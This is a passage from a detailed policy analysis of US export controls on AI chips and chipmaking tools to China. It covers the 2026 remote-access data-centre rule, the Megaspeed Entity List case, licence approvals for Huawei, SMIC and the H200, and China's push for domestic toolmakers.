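The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a truce with Beijing. Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the extension or the choice of date. While the suspension lasts, an exporter can sell the Malaysian distributor an ordinary processor without a licence unless some other control applies.

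### The AI Diffusion Rule

Ownership tests work only if someone identifies the owner. The Biden administration's last major chip rule instead limited how many chips most countries could receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in January, required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, then relaxed that requirement depending on which of three tiers a country was in.

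| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, among them Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Companies based in these countries could buy for use there without a cap |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Poland and Singapore | Licence needed for most sales, with a cap for each country |
| Third | China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

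The standard cap for each second-tier country from 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, the BIS measure of computing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap.

Large data-centre operators could exceed the national caps if they met American security standards, but they faced separate limits. For example, a qualifying American cloud company could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country.

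A cap works even when officials misjudge a buyer. If a company in Malaysia turned out to be a front, any chips it passed to China would still come out of Malaysia's limited allowance. The White House said the rule would build on the earlier chip controls by thwarting smuggling and closing other loopholes. The administration also wanted to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and a group of trusted countries, which explains why Poland, a NATO member with no record as a smuggling route, received a cap.

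Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Second-tier governments disliked their ranking, and the rule divided European Union members between two tiers. The Trump administration accepted much of this criticism. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

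A rule stays in the regulations even after the government announces that it won't enforce it, so for 18 months companies had to work out which provisions would not be enforced and which only restated older requirements. The rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of these provisions, including a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept an exception for chips sent abroad during manufacturing.

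### Renting the chips instead of buying them

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that a foreign business owned. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014. In those years the main worry was that software or technical data would cross a border. BIS saw no export in renting out a server, because the customer sends in a program and receives results while the server stays in place.

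This reasoning leaves a large gap if the purpose is to limit computing power. An engineer in Hangzhou can train a model on chips in Johor almost as easily as on chips in the next building. BIS had started to account for remote use before the November rule. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. But these conditions applied to chips whose sale to China BIS had approved, not to data centres elsewhere.

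The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips rather than treating rented computing as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS reviews applications case by case and calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", specifically the headquarters rule. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, and now they also need one to supply a data centre that will rent them to that subsidiary in large numbers.

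The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a Japanese company imports 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and signs a large contract with a Chinese AI developer a year later. The original seller did nothing wrong, but the Japanese company now needs a licence before it changes how it uses the chips, even if it never dealt with the exporter. It also needs one if the American chips are only a small part of a foreign-made server, because the usual de minimis exemption does not apply.

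Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which it did not regard as the same kind of threat. These include programs that choose products on a shopping site or videos in a feed.

The official explanation of the rule refers directly to circumvention. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule brings controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. The bureau also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

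The rule, as BIS describes it, covers overseas data centres. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data centre appears to remain outside this control, because the chips never leave the United States and so are not exported.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

Dividing the limit by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is about 95 standard servers with eight chips each. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough.

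A cluster of 760 H100s would be a substantial resource for an AI start-up but very little for a company trying to match the leading American laboratories, which train on clusters of more than 100,000 chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Their combined TPP is about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. On 760 chips, the same training would have taken a little over five months if nothing else had slowed it down. The limit would therefore have delayed a model like V3 but not prevented it.

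BIS anticipated that operators might split a large contract between buildings, so it counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each of two linked sites, neither site reaches the limit alone, but together they provide 15.8 million TPP, so the operator's supplier needs a licence.

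The same customer could rent 500 chips from each of three unrelated operators whose sites have no such links, and so have 1,500 chips without taking any data centre over the limit. Slow connections between the sites would make this a poor way to train one large model. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each site can keep its own copy and answer different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than use, even though BIS wants to restrict both.

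### Five countries and the advantage for American companies

A second part of the rule applies whether or not a data centre has Chinese customers. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will divert them. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Sellers don't need this licence for chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided they report the transactions.

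The next table shows how the rules apply to several sales of H100s, assuming that no buyer is on the Entity List and nobody plans a military or other forbidden use.

| Who receives the chips | October 2022 | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, in China | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Alibaba's subsidiary, in Singapore | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| A Japanese company, in Japan, that rents 2,000 of them to Alibaba | No licence | No licence | Licence |
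| A Singaporean company, in Singapore, with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| An American company, in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence | No licence, but the seller must report |
| A German company, in Germany, with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The third row shows the new control on remote access, and the fourth shows the control on the five countries. An American company in Malaysia avoids the five-country control but not the remote-access control. If it rents 2,000 H100s to Alibaba, its supplier needs a licence, just as the Japanese company's supplier does.

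The November rule sorts countries by their risk of diversion and gives American companies easier terms, much like the AI Diffusion Rule that the same document abolished. Unlike that rule, it leaves most of the world free to buy and sets no national cap, so Malaysia could in principle receive far more than 50,000 H100s if BIS approved the sales. Without a cap, the rule's effect depends on how well officials judge individual applications.

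### What companies object to

Morrison Foerster expected parts of the November rule but was surprised by others, which it says will have major consequences for many industries. It says companies should comment on the size of the limit and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. An operator with several connected sites may have to find out whether BIS would treat them as one. The operator may also decide to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest, which would lose some of the efficiency gained by connecting the sites.

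A sharper dispute concerns the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls several of these statements "contestable". Operators had been able to rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now concludes that some of those projects broke the law anyway, companies could face penalties for business they had good reason to think was lawful. Such a reinterpretation would be much harder to defend than a new restriction on future contracts.

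Operators also have to investigate who owns their customers, including whether people in China indirectly own or control them. This is difficult but familiar work, and finding out what customers do with the chips is harder. The same H100s can rank products for a shopping site during the day and train a language model at night, and an operator who rents out whole machines may see little more than how much power and data the machines use. The exception for recommender systems therefore depends largely on customers telling the truth, as the controls on SMIC's machines and TSMC's chip orders did.

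Companies in the five countries can make a different complaint. A Singaporean operator with no Chinese customers must wait for a licence, while an American competitor in Singapore can install the same chips after its supplier reports the sale. American authorities can inspect and punish an American company more easily, as BIS can point out, but that doesn't show that the Singaporean company is likely to divert chips. Exempting American companies also favours American cloud businesses. The rule gives no comparable exemption to operators from Japan or Germany, whose governments cooperate with Washington on other controls.

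The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how much computing power has reached Chinese companies through third countries. Prosecutors have some evidence of outright smuggling. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These are charges, not convictions, and they are little help in estimating how much computing Chinese companies rented, since renting was mostly legal and left no customs record.

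### Megaspeed

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that began as a spin-off from a Chinese games business. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025 (cited in Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). It described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. On paper, Megaspeed had a Singaporean parent, Swiftdata, which became its sole owner in November 2023.

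The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers to check how it was using the chips. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

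BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, with a presumption of denial for licence applications covering any item subject to the EAR. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice does not state that any diversion took place. Megaspeed had announced on 12 November that an American law firm would count its chips and review its compliance with export controls.

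One of the other six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Liang reports that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

If that report is right, at least some of the chips stayed in Malaysia, which makes the legal question harder than if someone had smuggled them into China. Until November 2026, BIS's published opinions treated renting computing to a Chinese company as outside the EAR. But the headquarters rule already required a licence if the chips themselves were "for" a Chinese company. Whether anyone broke the law could therefore depend on whether Speedmatrix bought the chips for its own rental business or on Alibaba's behalf.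 The remote-access rule makes that distinction much less important for large contracts, because the supplier now needs a licence in both cases.

BIS filed that rule for publication a week before it listed Megaspeed. Neither the rule's stated reasons nor the press release names the company, so the timing alone doesn't show that the investigation prompted the rule.

The listing used the oldest tool described here and shares some of its weaknesses. It came 17 months after the visit to Megaspeed, long after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, so its main effect will probably be to cut off spare parts and other suppliers. As with Fujian Jinhua, BIS acted on a risk and did not have to prove a violation, but Megaspeed had already received billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

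Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS had to name Swiftdata's subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand one by one. If the rule had been in force, the entry for Swiftdata would have covered every company in which it held at least half the shares. Malaysia's government is preparing to warn its data-centre operators about the listed companies, but any new subsidiary that Swiftdata registers before 10 January 2027 will not be on the list.

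## Licences, grace periods and bargaining

A licence requirement stops a sale only if officials refuse the licence. BIS tightened its rules on Huawei and SMIC in 2020, then approved most of the applications to supply them. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved exports of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, although few had arrived by November. A control is also weaker if buyers get long notice of it or the government is willing to trade it away.

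### Who reviews an application

BIS receives each application and usually refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approving it, refusing it, or approving it with conditions, such as a limit on quantity. If they disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce Department official decides. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president.

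Under a presumption of denial, licensing officials start from refusal, while case-by-case review gives them no default answer. Both policies rely on officials' judgment, so outcomes can change even when the rule doesn't. This happened in August 2021, when BIS began refusing most sales to SMIC's advanced factories.

The review policy also affects who applies for a licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply if they have a reasonable chance of approval. Approval rates under a presumption of denial can therefore look generous, since exporters with weak cases don't apply.

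BIS's "validated end-user" programme has let approved organisations, including some Chinese buyers, receive certain goods without a separate licence for each sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, stayed in the programme until December 2024. By then, BIS had for more than two years been restricting sales that helped Chinese toolmakers.

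### The approvals of 2020 and 2021

Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC, according to congressional documents that Reuters obtained and the Deccan Herald reported. BIS approved about 70 per cent of the applications for Huawei and 90 per cent of those for SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The period covered the last ten weeks of the first Trump administration and the first three months of the Biden administration.

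The SMIC figure follows from the wording of the company's listing, which applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for advanced chips. The Huawei figure is more surprising, because most sales to Huawei faced a presumption of denial. The exception BIS made in August 2020 for items that could support only 4G and older networks may partly explain it.

The dollar amounts greatly overstate what Huawei and SMIC received. A licence permits a sale but doesn't require it. Licences usually last four years, so suppliers request permission to sell as much as they might need to over that time, and two competitors can each get a licence for an order that only one of them will win. SMIC's 2021 revenue was about $5.4 billion, so it could not have bought $42 billion of American goods in six months. BIS can also revoke licences, as it did in May 2024 with some covering sales to Huawei.

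BIS complained that the figures could "mislead industry" because they were "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). But later figures were similar. In the first three months of 2022, BIS approved more than $23 billion of sales to Chinese companies on the Entity List and denied only 8 per cent of licences, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*. Michael McCaul, then the committee's chairman, pointed out that the head of BIS could start refusing licences on his own authority.

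### Huawei's fifteen months

Days after BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, it issued a temporary general licence, which let anyone carry out the transactions it described without applying for their own licence. It covered the upkeep of Huawei networks and phones already in use, to give telephone companies time to find other suppliers. BIS first issued it for 90 days, then extended it repeatedly until it expired in August 2020.

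In March 2020 BIS asked the public whether to continue the licence and received 25 comments. The 13 from companies and trade associations all supported continuing it. They warned of harm to customers in rural America, and of security gaps if millions of Huawei phones stopped receiving software updates. The other 12, from individuals or anonymous writers, wanted BIS to end it at once. BIS ended the licence but kept a narrower permanent permission for cybersecurity work.

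The general licence helped Huawei's customers more than it helped Huawei, which could not use it to buy chips for new products. Huawei built up its stock mainly through purchases that were still legal after the listing, such as those of chips from TSMC and from American companies' foreign factories. It reported inventories of about 167 billion yuan at the end of 2019, 73 per cent more than a year earlier.

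The May 2020 rule gave Huawei another opportunity to stock up on chips. BIS let foreign foundries deliver Huawei-designed chips for 120 days if production had already begun. Huawei could also buy foreign-made chips designed by other companies until the August rule three months later.

BIS granted the 120-day delay to spare foundries the loss of half-finished chips. The three-month delay was the time it took BIS to notice and close a gap in its own rule.

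### Whether the AI chip rules gave less warning

Any control that officials prepare slowly encourages early buying. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies may learn of a coming restriction during BIS's lengthy preparations, and that general licences can then allow sales to continue after it takes effect. China also made stockpiling easier in 2020, when its competition regulator set conditions that require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

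The next table compares the notice that BIS gave for Huawei's chips with the notice it gave for later controls on AI computing.

| Control | Date | Time left to buy or deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of Huawei's own design | 15 May 2020 | 120 days if production had begun |
| A100 and H100, by letter to Nvidia | 26 August 2022 | None |
| A800 and H800 | 17 October 2023 | A month as planned, about a week in practice |
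| High-bandwidth memory | 2 December 2024 | About four weeks |
| H20, by letter to Nvidia | April 2025 | None |
| Chips for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies | 16 November 2026 | Three days for new supplies, about three months for existing arrangements |

Formal notice has clearly become shorter, but BIS may not have learned to shorten it from the Huawei case. In 2015, it had already cited the danger of stockpiling as its reason for listing the supercomputer centres without warning.

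Shorter notice also solved only part of the problem, because buyers could order chips long before a ban was announced. Chinese companies could buy the A800 for almost a year and the H20 for well over a year before BIS changed the limits that the chips complied with. These gaps in the rules gave buyers far more time than any grace period in the table, just as the gap in the May 2020 rule had helped Huawei.

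### Software for magnets, and the H20

In 2025 the second Trump administration began to use chip controls in its trade talks with China. It required a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April. In May BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also reportedly held back other export control actions during tariff talks. In November BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce with Beijing.

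Chip-design software is well suited to this kind of bargaining because BIS can cut China off by writing to the three leading suppliers and can restore supply just as easily. BIS doesn't have to persuade the Dutch or Japanese governments, or rewrite a published rule that other companies have planned around.

The H20 case was different because the government also obtained money. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that would give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The American sellers would make the payments but could try to recover the cost by raising prices in China.

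Critics doubted that the arrangement was legal. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licences. The constitutional ban allows user fees, but calling the 15 per cent a licence fee would bring it into conflict with the statute. The Congressional Research Service left the question open because the answer depends on facts that were still emerging. A court may never settle it, because the companies with the clearest grounds to sue, Nvidia and AMD, both wanted the sales.

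### The terms for the H200

After a summit with Xi in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200. BIS published the rule for the new policy on 15 January 2026, and it took effect that day. BIS reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case only if the seller meets the conditions on performance, laboratory testing and customer screening, and lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Exports must not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

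The rule caps the volume shipped to China at half of what American customers have received of the same product. For all 879,000 approved chips to go to China, American customers would need to have received about 1.76 million chips of the same models. Nvidia and AMD sell these chips in very large quantities, so the cap is looser than it may sound.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment straight from there to China would still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The tariff on 10,000 chips worth $25,000 each would be $62.5 million.

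Collecting the money when the chips enter the country avoids the most obvious objection to the H20 terms, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. A critic could still argue that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax.

The rule also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on where it will use the chips. Alibaba can get case-by-case review for H200s it will use in Hangzhou, but its Singapore subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial. This makes sense if officials are worried about losing track of chips in third countries, but less sense if they want to limit Alibaba's computing power, which is the same wherever the chips are.

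Lawmakers objected at once. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Expert witnesses also warned that the chips could greatly help China's AI and military programmes, though they didn't think it was about to take the lead (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill on AI chip export licences, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

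### How many H200s China has bought

The Commerce Department must give licensing information to the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee on request, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks. The best figures on licences come from documents that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the totals as 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with some of the sales.

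The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. McGuire said it was "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30 per cent of the chips, and questioned whether Commerce had conducted a serious security review. The list does not by itself bar exports, but approvals on this scale are hard to reconcile with BIS's stated worry about military-civil fusion.

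Three people told The Information that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Commerce Department responded to criticism by saying that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that BIS had marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". The documents therefore don't support McGuire's description of the chips as "sent to China". The figures count approvals rather than shipments, as did the 2021 figures for Huawei and SMIC.

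Reuters found in May that no deliveries had taken place. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August China was admitting some chips under its own import licences, but each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

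In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia's sales give another way to estimate the total. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If these were all H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 chips. At the same prices, the 600,000 chips said to be in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion. Since few chips had shipped before that quarter, either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

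On this evidence, Chinese companies had probably bought somewhat fewer than 100,000 H200s under licence by late October, and had tens of thousands of them on the mainland. That would be roughly a tenth of the number BIS approved. No official count of deliveries is public, and the estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January policy remains in force, so other applications can go ahead. The defence bill before Congress would give lawmakers a say over such exports.

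### Should the United States bargain over controls?

Supporters can point to the magnets, which American manufacturers needed and began to receive again. They also argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and make American chipmakers more competitive. A Chinese developer who trains models on Nvidia chips will write programs for Nvidia's software and have less reason to buy from Huawei.

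The exchange of software for magnets was a limited success, though. China had tightened its licensing of magnets in April and the United States had restricted design software in May, so by July each side had mostly undone its own restrictions from that spring. Relaxing the control on the H200 was a much bigger concession. The chip had needed a licence for China since it first went on sale, and BIS had presumed denial. A government loses little by removing a control that it imposed in order to trade it away, but with the H200 the United States gave up part of a control that it had defended as necessary for national security.

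The argument about dependence also holds only if Beijing cooperates. Chinese companies clearly want the chips. In October an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. But Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s and wanted companies to use them for training, with priority for Chinese processors in running finished models. Under this plan, China would get American chips where its own are weakest and keep most of the remaining market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. This supports the critics' claim that sales fill gaps in China's supply, though the small number delivered has limited the harm so far.

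The damage to American credibility is harder to measure. If a control is negotiable, Beijing has a reason to create something to offer in exchange, and allies have a reason to ask why their companies should keep giving up sales. The Dutch complaint about Nvidia shows that the second problem is real. Officials can answer that governments have always adjusted controls when circumstances change. That answer would be more convincing if the administration had explained why the H200 was less dangerous in January 2026 than a few months before. It is also harder to defend when the government lifted the control in return for a share of the proceeds.

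The closest precedent for the H20 and H200 terms is Trump's decision in 2018 to spare ZTE at Xi's request. In both cases, Trump overrode a restriction that his own officials had defended during trade talks, and the government collected a large sum. But ZTE was being punished for violations, and its probation lets BIS punish it again if it breaks the rules. The H20 and H200 terms cover lawful sales to many buyers, which makes any later breach harder to detect and punish.

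Beijing's position had changed too. In 2018 ZTE could not survive without American chips, and Xi personally appealed to have its supply restored. In 2026 Washington approved the sale of H200s to China, but the Chinese government kept most of them out.

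## How China responded, and how that changed American policy

Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s fits a much older effort to stop relying on American chips. In his 2023 paper for CSIS, Allen argues that this effort became urgent in April 2018, when ZTE lost its American suppliers, and that China's leaders had settled on their response years before October 2022. If China had already decided to replace American technology almost regardless of expense or difficulty, the United States had little to gain by holding back in 2022.

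### The case for April 2018

Observers quickly saw that sanctioning ZTE could strengthen China's tech industry. Axios' *ZTE sanctions might strengthen Chinese tech* (2018) quoted James Lewis, a former Commerce Department official, who said the administration "probably didn't think twice" about the sanctions but that they would have "real effects". *In the Face of Adversity* (2018), an editorial in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, said the ban had "awakened China to a harsh reality".

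Allen points to a July 2018 series in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, as a sign that the leadership agreed. The series named 35 "chokepoints", technologies that China bought from the United States, Japan or Europe and would find extremely difficult to make itself. Seven concerned semiconductors, and together they covered nearly every stage of chip production. The Chinese government rarely publishes such a specific account of its own weaknesses.

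That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, referred to the ZTE ban when he told members of China's legislature that the country had to avoid "repeating this disaster". The same month, Xi said that foreign protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". State media removed the term "self-reliance" from their international editions. By September 2020 Xi was comparing the need for technological independence with China's nuclear weapons programme.

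China then increased government funding for its chip industry. It had created a national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with $21 billion in 2014, and it added $35 billion in 2019. Local governments set up 15 funds of their own, worth another $25 billion. In July 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Document No. 8, which exempted most chip companies from import duties and corporate profit taxes, in some cases for ten years. The document told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry, and it described imports of foreign equipment as necessary only "for a certain period of time".

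### Was self-reliance already the policy?

China had wanted its own chip industry long before the ZTE ban. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 the government set the goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial policy published the following year, set targets for chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm production by 2020 and 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm production by 2025. China was to make its own immersion lithography machines by 2025 and its own EUV machines by 2030.

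The ZTE ban cannot explain why China raised so much money for the second Big Fund. According to Firstpost's *China will consider accelerating its chip making technologies*, the fund had closed a new round worth an estimated $32 billion in March 2018, a month before the ban. The ban may explain how the fund spent some of that money, since two people said that it would now put more into domestic chip design and less into areas such as foreign acquisitions.

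Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war*, a 2021 investigation, puts the turning point later. It says that removing American leverage became a national priority in 2019, after the sanctions on Huawei. It also says that Beijing had regarded dependence on American technology as a security threat since Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Allen accepts that the actions against Huawei and Jinhua, the loss of EUV machines and the trade war all contributed.

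The evidence for Allen's claim that China's urgency increased is stronger than the evidence for the month he gives. China had the goal before 2018, but its chipmakers had done little to help reach it. They preferred proven foreign machines, and a manager at one chipmaker asked Nikkei who would "bother to use and try" local ones that might spoil production. The threat of sanctions gave these companies a commercial reason to do what Beijing had been urging for years.

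### What the companies did

YMTC, the flash-memory maker, is the best-documented example. According to Nikkei Asia, more than 800 people from YMTC and its local suppliers worked full-time for two years to trace the origin of everything in its production lines, down to the machines' screws and bearings. YMTC scored each supplier for geopolitical risk and counted American parts as the riskiest. It sent engineers to suppliers' factories to check whether they had reported the origin of their parts truthfully, and asked suppliers how they would find alternatives. It began this work in 2019, more than three years before BIS listed it.

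YMTC denied the report, according to Che in *China's top memory chip maker YMTC denies report it has secret plan*. It had reason to, because a company known to be preparing for sanctions might attract them. But given the denial, the figure of 800 rests on Nikkei's unnamed sources. YMTC's public statements were more modest. In September 2020 its head of supply-chain management said that over 80 per cent of its equipment came from the United States and Japan and that China did not have enough alternatives (TechCentral's *China’s top memory chip maker can’t wean itself off US gear* (2020)).

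Chinese toolmakers needed these customers for feedback as well as income, because a toolmaker improves a machine largely by learning how it fails in a working factory. People in the equipment business told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers often ran foreign and Chinese machines side by side with the same staff, who then told the Chinese toolmaker what to change.

By 2021, Chinese chipmakers understood that at least 30 per cent of the tools in a new production line should be Chinese, although no published rule required it. That unofficial minimum has since risen to 50 per cent, and YMTC's third factory in Wuhan has passed it, according to *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* (Tom's Hardware). YMTC now aims for 70 per cent but still depends on foreign tools for its most advanced memory (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

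Industry sources told CSIS that some Chinese chipmakers were also requiring foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain. The three largest American toolmakers had already moved much of their production for China abroad. Their sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of all chipmaking equipment exported there from the United States in 2016, and 3.1 times that value in 2024.

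### Chinese toolmakers in 2026

Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023 according to CSIS, or 15 per cent according to the research firm Bernstein. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) put their share at 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, the Chinese research company JiWei estimated it at about 23 per cent of the money spent and 35 per cent of the tools installed (이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). The share of tools is probably higher than the share of spending because Chinese machines are cheaper and do simpler jobs. These estimates use different methods, but the share has clearly risen fast.

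Chinese companies' progress varies greatly by type of tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they held about 2 per cent of the world market for deposition tools in 2019 and under 3 per cent for etching and cleaning tools. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) reports that by 2025 their share had risen to 9.8 per cent for deposition tools and 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning tools. Their largest share was 12.6 per cent, in machines that polish wafers flat between steps. In lithography they had 0.2 per cent. In 2024 they had less than 1 per cent of the market for the most precise deposition tools, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time.

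Making a chip requires every one of these steps, so a factory with a good Chinese etching machine still depends on ASML. However, the machine reduces the number of foreign suppliers that could stop production by withdrawing.

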